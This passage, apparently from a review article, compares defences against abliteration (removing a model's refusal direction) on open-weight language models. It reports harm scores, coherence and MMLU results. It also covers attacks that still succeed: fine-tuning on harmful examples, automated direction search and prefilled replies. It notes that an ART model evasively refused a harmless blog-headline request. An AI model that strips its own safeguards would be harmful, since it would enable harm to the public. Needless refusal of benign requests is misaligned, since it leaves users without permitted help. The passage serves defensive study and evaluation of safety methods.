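Brugere and colleagues trained INSEP and six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and ran the same five attacks on each. They scored harm from 0 to 1 according to how far the replies complied with harmful requests. The table gives some of their results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The stronger attack in the third column searches automatically for the most effective edit.

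| Defence | Harm after plain abliteration | Harm after automated search | Coherent replies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% | 78.2% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% | 78.2% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% | 77.7% |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% | 66.3% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% | 78.3% |

ReFAT hardly helped this model, and five of the eight models scored worse with it than with no defence on a combined measure of safety and usefulness. Nearly half of AMRA's replies were incoherent, so its excellent harm scores are misleading. Only 17% of the replies from the AMRA version of Gemma 2 2B directly addressed the question. ART held up well against plain abliteration but much less well against the automated search. It also made some answers evasive. When asked how to write a controversial blog headline, one ART model replied that it didn't know what the user meant.

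INSEP has the best results here, but its own developers ran the test. They used the other methods' published default settings, and most of those they tuned improved, by up to 0.32 on the combined measure, which runs from 0 to 1. They also found the attack directions using prompts from largely the same collections as INSEP's training prompts. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. The comparison left out DeepRefusal and the longer refusals, so the evidence for those still comes from their own developers' tests.

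None of the seven defences protected against fine-tuning. After 100 steps of training on harmful examples, the unprotected Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.73, and the defended versions scored between 0.71 and 0.79. INSEP and ART still worked well against removal of the direction, with harm scores of 0.15 and 0.05 under the worst abliteration attack, compared with 0.83 for the unprotected model.

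### If the knowledge is still there

Kuo and colleagues argue that every defence of this kind is limited because pre-training gives a model dangerous knowledge and refusal only stops the model from sharing it. Blocking one way of suppressing refusal leaves that knowledge in place, so an attacker can still try another direction, several directions, a prefilled reply or fine-tuning. Attackers can also combine methods. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding a prefilled opening to abliteration raised the success rate against SEAM from 41% to 80%.

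The fine-tuning results strongly support this objection. But routes may still differ in difficulty, and a defence can be worth having because it makes an attack harder. If plain abliteration stopped working, an attacker would have to fine-tune the model, which takes more memory and preparation. Some people would give up, or would damage the model in the attempt.

How much that helps depends on who has to do the extra work. If a defence raised the preparation time from one hour to 100 in the earlier example of 1,000 people sharing an edited model, the average would still be only 36 seconds per request. For a popular open-weight model, the defence has to deter the most determined attacker, because everyone else can download the result. A delay may still be useful if other safeguards improve in the meantime.

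Training a model to keep refusing without its refusal direction is easier to justify when the attacker's access is limited. An intruder who can change a hosted model's activations for an hour may be unable to fine-tune it. If the model still refuses after the intruder removes the direction, the simplest attack no longer works.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing harmful knowledge. One way is to filter documents about a dangerous subject out of the pre-training data. Removing the refusal direction from such a model would make it willing to answer, but its answers on that subject would be poor.

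Che and colleagues needed very little fine-tuning to restore knowledge that finished models had been trained to forget, probably because much of it was still in the weights. If filtering kept the knowledge out from the start, an attacker has to collect the missing material and train the model on it. The defence should be measured by how much training this takes, which cannot be inferred from a refusal rate.

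The approach suits subjects that depend on specialised facts, such as some of the biology in WMDP. It suits fraud, harassment or disinformation much less, because those draw on general writing and persuasion skills that a useful model needs. Even for biology, removing too much would make the model less helpful with medicine, while removing too little would leave facts that a capable model could piece together. A user could also paste the missing documents into the prompt or give the model a search tool, so the model would still need to refuse harmful requests.

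Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, the most expensive stage of development. A developer can add ART or longer refusals to a finished model, but would have to train a new model from scratch to use filtered data. Filtering also has no effect on the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.
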